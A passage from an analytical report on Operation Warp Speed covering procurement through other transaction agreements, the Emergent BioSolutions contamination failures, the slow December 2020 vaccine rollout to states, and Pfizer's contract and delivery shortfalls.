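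The programme already had some decision-makers separate from Slaoui. HHS said that the board, chaired by the two secretaries, approved investments every week, so this check added a few days at most to each decision. But the board depended on Slaoui for its scientific advice. A second expert without investments in the companies could have reviewed each recommendation before the weekly meeting with little delay. The FDA was a stronger check, because Slaoui had no say in authorization. Even if his influence had sent money to the wrong company, that company would still have had to convince the FDA that its vaccine worked.

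## Contracts outside normal procurement rules and what they cost in oversight

HHS withheld Slaoui's contract for more than five months. Several of the vaccine makers' contracts were even harder to obtain because DOD had placed them through a private firm, using a type of agreement that ordinary procurement rules do not cover.

### What an other transaction agreement leaves out

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how agencies choose, pay and supervise contractors. Other transaction agreements (OTAs) are federal contracts exempt from it. They date from the creation of NASA in the late 1950s, when the government wanted to attract small companies and inventors. According to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021), an agency needs specific authority from Congress to sign an OTA, but not to sign an ordinary contract. The two sides can then negotiate the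 terms from a "blank sheet of paper".

Several protections that normally come with a federal contract become weaker or optional.

- **Competition.** Ordinary bidding can take years, especially if a losing company protests. An OTA allows a quicker contest, for example among the members of an industry group. If a prototype project succeeds, DOD can order production from the same company without a new contest.
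- **Cost data.** An ordinary contract may require a company to set up a special accounting system for the government. OTA proposals typically contain less cost and other information.
- **Audit rights.** Standard clauses let government auditors examine a contractor's records. In an OTA the parties negotiate most of this access, although the law requires DOD's larger prototype agreements to give GAO access, with some exceptions.
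- **Patents.** Under the Bayh-Dole Act the government can "march in" and license a federally funded invention to another company, for instance if the owner fails to make it available on reasonable terms. An OTA can leave this right out.

DOD, HHS and the Department of Homeland Security committed at least $12.5 billion through other transaction agreements (OTAs) in the first year of the pandemic. That was 23 percent of their COVID-19 contracting, compared with 2 percent of all their contracting in 2019. Seven vaccine agreements accounted for $8.9 billion of the $12.5 billion.

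HHS needed DOD's help partly because HHS could use other transaction agreements (OTAs) only for advanced research and development, while DOD could also use them for production. HHS's contracting staff were also overwhelmed. DOD interpreted "prototype" very broadly, since Pfizer's prototype project included delivering 100 million doses. Pfizer had not finished that project by December 2020, so DOD could not use a production OTA without a new competition. DOD instead bought the next 200 million doses through ordinary contracts worth $4 billion.

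### Why the awards were fast

GAO found that six vaccine OTAs took a median of 54 days from the government's request for proposals to the award, with a range of 27 days to about eight months. Earlier GAO audits had found medians of nearly 10 months for 11 of DOD's prototype OTAs and about 9 months for 129 ordinary contracts for weapon systems. The samples are too different for a precise comparison, but they provide no evidence that OTAs are faster in normal times. Some officials also told GAO that OTAs are not always faster.

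Several other measures saved time. The Army already had an agreement with a group of medical companies and could add vaccine projects to it. The Army let Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca start work before agreeing on the total cost or the full scope, and it completed those terms in December. The CARES Act let a lower official approve the largest agreements. It also let DOD notify Congress after an award instead of 30 days before, and DOD did so within a week each time.

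Ordinary contracts could be quick too. Moderna received an order for 100 million doses under an ordinary contract on 11 August, less than two weeks after the award to Sanofi and GSK. On the day the request arrived, HHS gave the American Red Cross a contract to start collecting blood plasma, leaving the terms for later.

Unfinished terms are risky in either form. The Army Corps of Engineers ordered a field hospital in New York within about a week, before deciding what equipment the hospital needed. The hospital cost $155 million, weather damaged it, and it never treated a patient.

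### How the money reached the vaccine makers

The private firm was Advanced Technology International (ATI), a nonprofit that manages consortia (groups of companies) for the government. NPR's *How Operation Warp Speed's Big Vaccine Contracts Could Stay Secret* (2020) revealed its role that September. The process had five steps.

1. In April 2016 the Army signed a 20-year base agreement with ATI, with a ceiling of $10 billion. It covered a consortium that developed medical defences for troops against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
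2. In March and April 2020 DOD discussed using this consortium for COVID-19. The government then added money and new terms to the base agreement.
3. ATI sent the government's requests to the members, collected their proposals and checked that they were complete.
4. Federal officials chose the companies and the amounts.
5. DOD committed the money to ATI, which signed an agreement with each chosen company and passed the money on.

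Robert Tuohy, ATI's former chief operating officer, told NPR that nobody had explicitly told the firm it was working for Operation Warp Speed. Pfizer and Novavax had to join the consortium, whose original purpose was protecting troops. Kathryn Ardizzone of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that studies intellectual property, asked whether the work had strayed too far from that purpose. Tuohy answered that the consortium's mission was flexible by design.

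The table gives the sums that the government had committed by mid-March 2021.

| Company | OTAs through ATI | OTAs signed directly | Ordinary contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $2.0 billion | None | $4 billion |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | None | None listed |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | None | None listed |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion | None listed |
| AstraZeneca | None | $1.3 billion | None listed |
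| Moderna | None | None | $5.3 billion |

In total, $7.2 billion went through ATI, including funding for a COVID-19 treatment from Regeneron and smaller items. The firm waived its usual fee and kept about 0.12 percent, or roughly $9 million, to cover its costs. The main drawback of using an intermediary was reduced public access.

### What the public could not see

NPR asked HHS for the $1.6 billion Novavax contract under the Freedom of Information Act, and HHS replied that it had "no records". ATI, a private body, had signed the contract with Novavax, and DOD had supplied the money. Ardizzone doubted that the Act could be used to obtain agreements held by a private body.

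NPR (2020) reported that Representative Lloyd Doggett and his colleagues had drafted a bill for a public database of COVID-19 spending without knowing that some of the largest contracts went through a third party. The existing federal procurement database listed ATI as the recipient of the $7.2 billion and had no way to record which consortium members got the money. HHS had also entered $1.55 billion of its own OTAs there as ordinary contracts.

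Paul Ostrowski, who ran supply and production for the programme, said on 16 September that the contracts were "releasable to an extent" and would appear at some point. HHS began posting them only later that autumn (KRCU, 2020). By then journalists and members of Congress had been asking for them for months, and at least two nonprofits had sued over unanswered requests (Lupkin, 2020, *A Federal Coronavirus Vaccine Contract Released At Last, But Redactions Obscure Terms*). The first contract posted was heavily redacted even though it had not gone through ATI, so the intermediary was not the only source of secrecy.

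The agreements released in November varied. Johnson & Johnson's $1 billion agreement lacked the customary protections against price gouging, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Ardizzone told WCLK (2020) that it also limited the government's ability to bring in another manufacturer during a shortage. But NPR (2020) found that Novavax's agreement, which ATI had also issued, appeared to include march-in rights, which suggests that an OTA could include them.

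The missing patent rights probably mattered little in 2020 and 2021. No federal agency had ever used march-in rights, and the vaccine makers were short of materials and factory space, which a patent licence would not have supplied. The rights would have mattered more if a company had later charged an unreasonable price.

GAO's other concern was ATI's influence on decisions that only federal officials may make. For one set of OTAs, covering wearable COVID-19 detectors, ATI analysed the applicants' costs before an Army officer judged whether those costs were fair. Federal policy allows contractors to do such work if the agency plans closer supervision. GAO reviewed six OTAs that went through ATI and found no documented plan for any of them. The Army replied that its officers had supervised ATI and kept authority over the decisions. GAO did not report that ATI had steered an award.

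### Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore

The programme's worst manufacturing failure was at Emergent BioSolutions and had little to do with ATI. Emergent, a Maryland company that sold anthrax and smallpox vaccines to the government, had held an HHS contract since 2012 to keep factory space ready for emergencies. On 24 May 2020 BARDA placed a $628 million order under that contract, mostly to reserve space at Emergent's plants, including Bayview in Baltimore. The government paid about $27 million a month for the space, whether or not Emergent made anything. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca then hired Emergent to make the bulk substance for their vaccines, for $482 million and $174 million respectively.

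Officials already had warnings about Bayview. On 1 April BARDA's own analysts had reported "substantial evidence" that the plant did not follow good manufacturing practice, the FDA's minimum standards for making drugs safely. FDA inspectors visited the same month and found that staff lacked training and the plant did too little to prevent contamination and mix-ups.

More warnings followed the order. On 11 June the FDA told Emergent that it was not ready for commercial production. Six days later Carlo de Notaristefani, the programme's lead manufacturing adviser, reported "significant" risks in staffing and compliance. His report appears in *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a staff memo from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. That month the executive in charge of Emergent's manufacturing wrote to a colleague that "room to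 improve" was "a huge understatement". In July HHS added $30 million, later cut to $20 million, to Emergent's awards. In August it gave the contracts a priority rating, saying the company had the required experience and capacity.

Emergent started making AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July without having fixed all the problems. Bacteria or other microbes ruined seven batches in October and November, and Emergent lost about 30 million Johnson & Johnson doses in December. The following February, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed yellow tags marking two containers of Johnson & Johnson vaccine as possibly faulty, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). They put the tags back that evening. An outside consultant to Emergent wrote that the purpose was "to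 avoid drawing attention" to the containers.

On 5 March 2021, Johnson & Johnson's tests flagged a batch that turned out to contain material from the AstraZeneca vaccine. The most likely cause was contact with waste leaving the AstraZeneca area. Johnson & Johnson told Emergent on 16 March, and Emergent told HHS ten days later. In April the Biden administration put Johnson & Johnson in charge of the plant and ended AstraZeneca production there, and the FDA then had all production stopped. Emergent resumed production in August, but the new batches also failed.

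By August 2022 the House committees counted about 525 million lost doses:

- about 240 million lost to poor quality in late 2020 and early 2021;
- 60 million AstraZeneca doses that expired in quarantine;
- 225 million Johnson & Johnson doses made after the plant reopened.

The FDA released about 180 million doses made before the shutdown after tests showed they were safe. The count of lost doses is approximate because the losses were mostly bulk ingredient (Bruggeman and Pezenik, 2022, *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds*) and the number of doses in a batch varies. Emergent called an earlier total of 400 million inaccurate and said it had cooperated fully with the government (KFF Health News, *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*). At a hearing in May 2021, its chief executive apologized and accepted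 some of the blame. The company told the FDA that suddenly having to produce two vaccines at full scale had strained the plant.

### Robert Kadlec's earlier work for Emergent

Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who had proposed Operation Warp Speed, also oversaw BARDA. Emergent had agreed to pay him $120,000 a year as a consultant from 2012 to 2015, before he joined HHS. House investigators said he had awarded Emergent's contracts, including a $2 billion smallpox vaccine contract in 2019. They questioned the connection but did not show that it had influenced the 2020 order.

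Kadlec told the investigators that nobody had informed him of the inspectors' findings before the order, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). He said he had not known of the later audits in June, July and September either, and conceded that their findings were "kind of a big deal". If he is right, BARDA's April warning did not reach the official above it within eight weeks. BARDA lost its director, Rick Bright, during those weeks, which may have contributed.

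Democratic staff wrote the committees' reports on a Republican administration's contract, and the wording is often harsh. But the reports quote internal emails and audits at length, and Peter Marks of the FDA made a similar criticism of his own agency, telling the committees "Shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's experience meant it could make the vaccines well.

### Would ordinary procurement have caught the problem?

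The government found the problem before it placed the order, so better detection would not have been enough to prevent the failure. Emergent's order also did not depend on an OTA. Officials later considered ending the contract for default but ended it for the government's convenience, and those are the two standard ways to end an ordinary procurement contract. The OTAs played a smaller part in the failure by helping to pay the two vaccine companies that hired Emergent.

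A fresh competition might have made officials compare Bayview with other plants, but there were few to choose from, and the ordinary rules allow agencies to skip competition in an emergency. By mid-June 2020, agencies had awarded more than half of $17.8 billion in pandemic contracts without competition, according to Law360's *GAO Says Most Of $17.8B In COVID-19 Deals Not Competitive* (2020).

Different payment terms would probably have helped more. HHS could have withheld part of the monthly fee until the FDA's April findings were resolved. It could also have limited Bayview to one vaccine, as it did after the contamination. Johnson & Johnson decided to start production there only on 19 November, so Emergent had almost six months to train staff and repair the plant. Pausing AstraZeneca's production would not have harmed American patients, because the FDA never authorized that vaccine. Officials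 could not have known this in July 2020, when a pause would have seemed a major setback.

### Which checks came in time

| Check | When it reported | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA and FDA reviews of Bayview | April–September 2020 | HHS placed the order and then added to it |
| HHS inspector general on Slaoui's status | July 2020 | Nothing |
| GAO on emergency contracting | July 2020 | No known vaccine award |
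| NPR's reporting and the nonprofits' lawsuits | By October 2020 | HHS began to publish contracts |
| FDA inspection of Bayview | April 2021 | Production stopped until August |
| DOD inspector general on consortium OTAs | April 2021 | DOD agreed to seek database changes |
| GAO on pandemic OTAs | July 2021 | From June 2022 the database could name consortium members |
| House committees on Emergent | May 2021–August 2022 | Johnson & Johnson moved to end its agreement |

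Only the first reviews of Bayview came early enough to prevent the failure, and the FDA had no say over what HHS bought. The FDA could stop unsafe vaccine from reaching patients, and Johnson & Johnson's own tests caught the contaminated batch, so the checks protected patients much better than they protected the government's money.

By the time the House inquiry opened, the contamination was public and HHS had begun to withhold payments. HHS ended the contract in November 2021, having paid $330 million and avoided paying another $320 million. The inquiry may have added pressure, but the contamination was reason enough to do so. The inquiry had a clearer effect on Johnson & Johnson, whose representatives said the story of the removed tags "signaled a shift from capability to misconduct". Three weeks after that story was reported, the company told Emergent that it intended to end their agreement.

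GAO's reviews were mandatory and regular, but audits usually happen after a contract is signed. GAO's report on OTAs came out nine months after the last of the initial vaccine agreements.

### Costs that speed required and costs that it did not

Some loss of oversight saved time. A 30-day wait to notify Congress could have added up to a month to awards that took a median of 54 days. Full bidding would have taken longer. Waiting for complete terms would have delayed the start of work at Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca by two to five months, at a time when each month of delay cost billions of dollars.

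Keeping the contracts secret after they were signed saved no time. HHS had some reason to hide prices while it was still bargaining with other companies, but not to hide patent clauses or the names of the companies contracted through ATI. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told NPR that the wartime effort to produce penicillin would have been a better model than the Manhattan Project, whose secrecy the vaccine programme did not need. Writing a plan to supervise ATI would have taken only days, as would requiring an official to answer BARDA's warning in writing before signing Emergent's order.

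Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021) reported that DOD told GAO in 2021 that agencies were unlikely to use OTAs in future emergencies and that a better tracking system was not worth the money. GAO disagreed, and HHS officials had told GAO that they wanted to use consortia more. In February 2022, the agencies that run the database discussed a way to flag OTAs signed for disasters, but none saw a need for it. GAO has closed 12 of its 14 recommendations. The two still open are for DOD and HHS to tell their contracting staff how to supervise firms like ATI.

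## The handoff to the states in December 2020

The contracts secured doses, which then had to be given to people. Vaccination began on 14 December 2020. By the morning of 6 January 2021 the government had distributed 17,288,950 doses, according to CDC's public tracker, *COVID-19 Vaccinations in the United States*. Health providers had reported giving a first dose to 5,306,797 people, about 31 percent of the doses distributed. The tracker did not count second doses, but hardly anyone was due one before 4 January.

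### From the factory to an arm

General Perna, the chief operating officer, described the weekly routine in Rev's *Defense Officials Press Conference on Operation Warp Speed Transcript December 21* (2020). The steps below combine his account with GAO's audit of the rollout, *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

1. **Release.** The manufacturer tests each batch. Federal officials could allocate only doses that had passed quality control.
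2. **Allocation.** On Tuesday federal officials told each of CDC's 64 awardees, most of them states, how many doses it could have. They divided the supply by adult population.
3. **Planning.** State officials had until Thursday to decide which hospitals, pharmacies and clinics would receive vaccine.
4. **Ordering.** On Thursday the doses became available to order, and each state sent in its quantities and delivery addresses.
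5. **Delivery.** The boxes arrived between Monday and Friday of the following week. Pfizer dispatched its own vaccine and the distributor McKesson dispatched Moderna's. FedEx and UPS carried both.
6. **Injection.** A provider gave the dose to someone in a group to which the state had given priority.
7. **Reporting.** The provider had 72 hours to report the injection to the state, which had another 24 hours to check the data before passing them to CDC.

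A dose allocated on a Tuesday could reach a clinic ten days later, and the injection could take four more days to appear in CDC's figures, although CDC counted the dose as distributed as soon as it shipped.

The priority groups followed advice from CDC's committee of vaccine experts, but states could depart from it. On 1 December the committee recommended vaccinating health workers and residents of long-term care homes first. It did not recommend who should come next until 20 December, six days after vaccination began. That second group, about 49 million people, was made up of people aged 75 and over and "frontline essential workers" such as police officers, teachers and grocery staff. Another 129 million would follow, including people aged 65 to 74 and younger adults with high-risk medical conditions.

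The deliveries mostly went well. The carriers delivered 2.9 million Pfizer doses in the first week, reaching every state and territory, according to the Department of War's *Operation Warp Speed Goes on Offense Against COVID-19* (the Defense Department took that name later). Moderna's vaccine was easier to handle because it could be stored at standard freezer temperatures and came in boxes of 100 doses, which suited small and rural sites.

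### Where federal command ended

Federal command ended when the vaccine reached the delivery address, which the state had chosen. Hospitals, pharmacies and local health departments took over from there. Perna told reporters that the pace of vaccination "is dictated and executed by the states".

The federal government arranged vaccination through to the injection for two groups of people. Five federal bodies, including the Veterans Health Administration and the Bureau of Prisons, received their own doses. For long-term care homes, the government had enlisted the pharmacy chains CVS and Walgreens to visit and vaccinate residents and workers. Perna said more than 70,000 homes were involved. The visits began on 21 December with Pfizer's vaccine and on 28 December with Moderna's. States had to transfer doses to the pharmacies before the visits, so the plan required some doses to wait.

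By then, CDC had written a planning playbook for the states, and the programme's regional teams had spent months helping them prepare, according to DVIDS, a military news service. But federal officials ran their planning exercises with state governments, and some of the local health departments and hospitals that would give the injections did not take part. They lacked basic information, such as how many doses would come and when.

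CDC's Vaccine Tracking System recorded shipments, while states reported injections through their own systems. Officials in one state had to add functions to theirs during the pandemic, and some officials had trouble getting separate systems to exchange data.

The states had received little money. GAO counts about $340 million for vaccine preparation, or roughly one dollar per American. The initial awards to the six vaccine companies were nearly 40 times as large. Of the state money, HHS announced $200 million in September and scheduled the other $140 million for 15 December, the day after the first injections. The states had also received $140 million in June. HHS announced more than $3 billion for state vaccination campaigns only in January 2021, after Congress had passed a new relief law.

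### Shrinking forecasts and smaller allocations

Earlier in 2020, officials had forecast 100 million doses by the end of the year. By December they expected about 40 million, 60 percent fewer, because production was running behind plan. They planned to hold back half of those for second injections, which left about 20 million first doses. Comparing the 20 million with the original 100 million exaggerates the cut, because the larger number includes second doses.

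The meaning of the 20 million target also changed. On 15 December Slaoui said he expected to have "immunized 20 million of our American people" that month, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Later in December officials promised only to make doses available to 20 million people, according to CBS News. A spokesman said the programme would allocate 20 million first doses by the end of the month and continue distributing them into the first week of January, according to *As year-end approaches, vaccine rollout remains woefully behind schedule*, a CNN report on KTVZ. By 6 January, 17.3 million doses had been distributed, slightly short of even this target.

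The dispute with the states began in the first week of vaccination. Federal officials had sent states a forecast of their Pfizer doses for the second week, but state health departments then learned that they would receive 20 to 40 percent fewer doses than they had expected, according to American Oversight, a group that obtains and publishes government records. GAO found that the second allocation of Pfizer's vaccine was more than 25 percent below the first in 51 of the 55 jurisdictions with data. Nationally, it fell from 2.9 million doses to about 2 million. Moderna's first 5.9 million doses more than made up for the drop, but states had already planned storage and appointments around the Pfizer forecast.

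Pfizer (2020) denied responsibility on 17 December, saying it had shipped all 2.9 million doses the government had asked for and had millions more in its warehouse but no instructions to send them. An unnamed official quoted in Medical Xpress (2020) said that states would get their full weekly allocation, spread over several days. GAO's figures contradict this, since they show that the allocations themselves had shrunk.

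On 19 December Perna took the blame, telling reporters, "I failed. I'm adjusting," according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *General sorry for ‘miscommunication’ over vaccine shipments* (2020). In The Hill's *Top official apologizes for vaccine ‘miscommunication,’ says US still on track*, he called the mistake a "planning error" and cited a delay between doses being available and being releasable. He did not answer questions about the details but said that neither Pfizer nor the governors were at fault. The next day, in a CNN interview listed in KFF Health News' *Operation Warp Speed Chief Takes Blame For Vaccine Distribution Error*, Slaoui attributed the shortfall to a two-day lag that nobody had predicted.

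Perna and Pfizer could both have been right, because a finished dose can sit in a warehouse while inspectors complete their checks. The government had also decided to hold back second doses, so about 2.9 million of the doses in Pfizer's warehouse were probably reserved for the people vaccinated that week.

Perna's account does not explain why the planners relied on a forecast that Pfizer could not meet. An NPR investigation carried by WGCU News (2021) gives a likely reason. The programme expected Pfizer to supply more than two-thirds of the vaccine due in late 2020, but Pfizer's first contract required only limited reports to the government about delays. It also gave the government no right to station an official in Pfizer's plants. Several people familiar with the matter told NPR that Pfizer's estimates kept dropping and that officials did not know how many doses were coming. A Pfizer spokeswoman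 disputed that the company had concealed information and said it had offered "full transparency". Pfizer said officials had visited its plants, but occasional visits and weekly meetings do not replace a contractual duty to report delays.

Federal officials confused the states again in January. On the 12th, Azar announced three changes. He urged states to open vaccination to everyone aged 65 and over and to younger people with documented medical conditions. He said that in two weeks the government would start allocating doses according to how quickly each state used them and how many older residents it had. He also said the government was releasing its whole supply instead of keeping second doses in reserve, so some states expected larger deliveries. Three days later he acknowledged that there was no stockpile of second doses to release. By 11 February officials were again describing an allocation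 formula based on adult population.

### The early numbers

The table shows the national totals at four dates. The injection figures for the first three dates include only first doses, and the March figure also includes second doses.

| Date | Doses distributed | Injections reported | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2020 | 12.4 million | 2.8 million | 23% |
| 6 January 2021 | 17.3 million | 5.3 million | 31% |
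| 13 January 2021 | 29.4 million | 10.3 million | 35% |
| 27 March 2021 | 180.6 million | 147.8 million | 82% |

The nursing-home programme was well behind the rest. By 6 January CVS and Walgreens had received 3,416,875 doses and given first doses to 511,635 people, using 15 percent of their supply. Excluding this programme raises the national share of distributed doses that had been given from 31 to 35 percent.

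Axios' *U.S. set to end 2020 with just over 3 million vaccine doses* (2020) quoted Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, as saying that the country was "largely missing the narrow window" in which vaccines could have reduced the deaths expected in January. The outgoing Trump White House defended the rollout, saying the country had the best early vaccination rate in the G20. That comparison may be fair, but it does not explain why two-thirds of the doses were still unused.

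### Why so many doses waited

Late reporting accounted for some of the gap. Perna estimated that CDC's tracker was 72 to 96 hours behind, according to The Dispatch's *Why Is It Taking So Long to Administer COVID Vaccinations?*, and the Trump White House said that some places reported five or six days late. In the week after 6 January, providers reported about 710,000 first doses a day. At that pace, a 96-hour lag would have hidden 2.8 million injections, and adding them raises the share of doses used on 6 January from 31 to 47 percent. Even with that adjustment, more than half of the doses had not reached anyone. Perna pointed out that some of these were in transit, because CDC began counting doses when they shipped.

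The holidays also slowed vaccination. Christmas and New Year both fell within the first three weeks, when many staff were away. Providers reported about 360,000 first doses a day between 30 December and 6 January, and the pace almost doubled in the following week. No new federal policy could have caused that change so quickly, since HHS announced the $3 billion only in January and Azar did not ask states to widen eligibility until the 12th. The end of the holidays is a better explanation, along with growing practice and a larger supply of doses.

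On 21 December, Perna told reporters that the states "have great plans". On 30 December, he blamed the shortfall on bad weather, the holidays and inefficient state planning, according to The Washington Times (2020).

State and local officials complained instead that federal help came too late and changed too often. Between 6 January and 1 February, GAO interviewed national associations of health officials, hospitals, doctors and nurses, and one county health officer. They described having to hire and train staff for vaccination clinics while treating patients and tracing infections. These groups had an interest in blaming the federal government, and GAO did not report how many of them made each complaint. But the funding dates support them, because clinics could not easily recruit vaccinators in November with money that arrived in January.

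Staff were short partly because money was short, so counting the two as separate causes would exaggerate their weight. Staff were also short because hospitals were full of COVID-19 patients in December, and CBS News described local health providers as short-staffed and exhausted. More federal money in the autumn would have paid for clinics and temporary staff, but it could not have supplied many more nurses during a winter wave.

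In September 2020 GAO recommended that HHS, with DOD's support, set a date for a national plan covering both distribution and vaccination, and that the plan explain how federal agencies would coordinate with everyone else. In late December Congress required CDC to deliver an updated distribution strategy by 26 January 2021. At the end of January GAO reported that the first results had fallen short of officials' expectations. CDC did not prepare a first version of the strategy until March, and GAO described it as high-level. Better guidance would probably have helped most with small practical questions. Some hospitals, for example, did not know whether they were supposed to vaccinate local health workers they did not employ.

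The priority rules also slowed vaccination by restricting the first doses to health workers and care-home residents, some of whom were not ready to accept them. Several of the groups GAO interviewed said that fewer care-home staff than expected were willing. Opening vaccination to more people would have used up doses faster, but some people at lower risk would have been vaccinated before others at higher risk. Widening eligibility quickly could also cause confusion. An association representing local health departments told GAO that they had done little or no planning for vaccinating everyone over 65 when Azar recommended it.

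Every state had the same federal guidance, the same weekly ordering cycle and doses in proportion to its adult population, yet the results varied widely. In early January, West Virginia was among the fastest states, while Alabama and Georgia were among the slowest. Late money and weak guidance can help to explain the low national average, but they cannot by themselves explain the differences between states, so local organization must account for some of them. West Virginia had declined the CVS and Walgreens arrangement and used local pharmacies for its care homes. It is a small state, though, and its method might not have worked as well in a large one.

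The nursing-home programme is also evidence against blaming the states alone. It relied on two national pharmacy chains under a federal arrangement, and it used a smaller share of its doses than the rest of the country did, partly because it started a week later and had to schedule visits to tens of thousands of homes. But even by mid-January it had used only 26 percent of its doses, according to CDC figures in The Jerusalem Post. Federal control of every step up to the injection would not necessarily have made the December rollout faster.

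Late money and the timing of the holidays seem to be the most important causes of the slow start. The evidence that late money mattered is indirect, since nobody can show how many more people the states would have vaccinated in December if they had received the $3 billion in October. The amount was small compared with the likely benefit. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that each month of earlier vaccine production was worth about $130 billion. At that rate, the $3 billion would have paid for itself by bringing vaccination forward one day.

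### Before and after 20 January 2021

Vaccination was already accelerating quickly when President Biden took office on 20 January. Providers reported an average of about 175,000 first doses a day in the last two weeks of December and about 710,000 a day by the second week of January. Biden's first goal, 100 million doses in his first 100 days, required a million doses a day, including second doses, which was not far above the pace he inherited. The country met the goal on 19 March, after 58 days.

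The pace of vaccination kept rising under the new administration, mainly because supply grew. From 13 January to 27 March, providers gave nearly 1.9 million doses a day on average, including second doses. Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson released about 8 million doses a week until mid-February and about 24 million a week from late February to late March, reaching a total of 226 million by 29 March. The government had ordered 500 million doses from these companies before the end of 2020, so the previous administration's contracts covered every dose that Americans received in those months.

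States also became better at using the doses they received, which supply does not explain. On 13 January, the unused doses would have lasted almost four weeks at the pace of vaccination at the time. By 27 March, they equalled about a week and a half of deliveries. Several changes could have contributed, but they overlapped too much in time to separate their effects. States had the $3 billion and more experience, and from late January the federal government told them their allocations three weeks ahead instead of one.

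The new administration also extended federal command further into the delivery of vaccines. From 11 February it sent doses directly to retail pharmacies, through a partnership with 21 chains and networks that had more than 40,000 locations, and later that month to community health centres. By 26 March, 6,838 federal staff were working at 997 vaccination sites, including 2,905 from DOD. GAO wrote in April that it was too early to tell how much these measures had helped.

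## Pfizer, treatments, tests and the British taskforce as checks on what made the difference

By the summer of 2021 the United States had more than enough vaccine for its adults, but that success does not show which parts of OWS produced it. Comparing OWS with efforts that lacked some of its features can help identify them. Pfizer did without most of the government's assistance. The American programmes for treatments and tests used the same tools with less money and looser management. The United Kingdom bought vaccines early through a small civilian taskforce. These few cases differ in many ways at once, so they can make an explanation more or less likely but cannot prove it.

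### Why Pfizer refused development money

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were already testing vaccines in people when they signed a contract with the US government in July 2020. According to Pfizer (2020), the government would pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses and could acquire up to 500 million more. It would pay only when it received the doses, after the FDA had authorized or approved the vaccine, so the companies would get nothing if the vaccine failed.

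Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, said Pfizer could lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to Scrip's *How Pfizer Crafted Its Own 'Operation Warp Speed' For The COVID-19 Vaccine*. He said Pfizer could write this off without going bankrupt, whereas Moderna needed government support. He also said government officials wanted to discuss the trial and take any change back to a committee, while Pfizer made such decisions within five minutes.

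Refusing the money also let Pfizer keep almost all its intellectual property rights and avoid the taxpayer protections in most government contracts that fund inventions, according to NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021).

The purchase still gave officials some influence over the trial. Slaoui told NPR that Pfizer was the hardest company to persuade to use a study design similar to the other companies', because it was taking no research money. Officials answered that they would commit to buying a vaccine only if they could compare it with its competitors.

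### The dispute over credit

When Pfizer announced its efficacy results on 9 November 2020, Vice President Mike Pence credited the administration's partnership with industry. Kathrin Jansen, Pfizer's head of vaccine research, had told the *New York Times* that the company was "never part of the Warp Speed". A spokeswoman then said Jansen was referring to research money, and that Pfizer did belong to the programme as a supplier. The Dispatch's *Does Operation Warp Speed Deserve Credit for Pfizer's Success* quotes James Capretta of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued that the government's advance purchase had helped Pfizer take on the risk of developing the vaccine.

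*Germany funded the development of Pfizer's COVID vaccine* (Griffin and Armstrong, 2020) instead credits the German government with the public funding. But BioNTech's €375 million German grant came in September, weeks after the large trial had started, so it can't be why the companies began either.

The American order also came too late to prompt the decision to run the large trial. Pfizer announced the order on 22 July, five days before the trial started, and said in the same announcement that the trial might begin that month. However, the prospect of a large American order may have prompted the decision earlier.

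Pfizer's own figures suggest that the American order covered at most about a fifth of the revenue the company needed to break even. Ahuja and colleagues gave the leading mRNA vaccines a 21.6 percent chance of success. At those odds, a company that risked $2 billion to $2.5 billion would need about $9 billion to $12 billion in revenue from a successful vaccine to break even, not counting the cost of making the doses. Pfizer must have been counting on other buyers, and it said in July that it was in advanced talks with several governments.

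Pfizer would probably have developed its vaccine without the American contract. The contract made Pfizer's investment safer and secured Americans early access to doses. The government's money probably mattered much more to Moderna, which needed it for its trial and its factories.

### Pfizer's missed deliveries

The July contract projected 40 million doses by the end of 2020. In late summer Pfizer raised its estimate to 50 million. It had cut the estimate to 22 million by the first week of December and cut it again to 18 million later that month. It finally released 16 million.

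On 10 November Azar said on television that Pfizer would deliver about 20 million doses a month, starting at the end of November. Paul Mango, his deputy chief of staff, told NPR that "the truth was being concealed from us". Pfizer denied this and pointed out that the contract called its delivery dates estimates. In a news release the day before Azar spoke, the company had cut its worldwide forecast for 2020 from 100 million doses to 50 million. Officials could have seen from this that something was wrong, but not how many doses the United States would lose.

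Pfizer blamed the slow build-up of its raw material supply and a trial result that came later than planned. It had not received the priority ratings or the factory help that the other five companies did.

Pfizer received priority ratings with its second contract, in December, and by mid-July 2021 it had released all 300 million doses it had promised the United States. It had also doubled its batch sizes, started making its own lipids and cut production time from 110 days to 60, so this record does not show how much of the recovery came from the ratings.

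The shortfall of 24 million doses probably delayed fewer than 24 million vaccinations. By early January, providers had reported using less than a third of the distributed doses, so many of the missing doses would have sat in freezers too. Slaoui still accepted that millions of people could have been immunized a few weeks earlier if deliveries had been on time.

### Treatments and tests

OWS also covered treatments and diagnostic tests. D'Souza and colleagues found that these two efforts shared much of the vaccine programme's design. Each had one scientific and one operational leader, backed several products at once and paid for manufacturing at risk. But they had smaller budgets, less clearly defined portfolios and looser management. By October 2020, OWS had spent less than $1 billion on three antibody treatments and almost $10 billion on six vaccines.

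The treatment team gave priority to monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made copies of the proteins that the immune system uses against a virus. They were relatively easy to manufacture, and doctors could use them to prevent or treat infection. The government guaranteed purchases and supported large-scale production before the trials had finished. The antibodies soon became less effective as the virus evolved.

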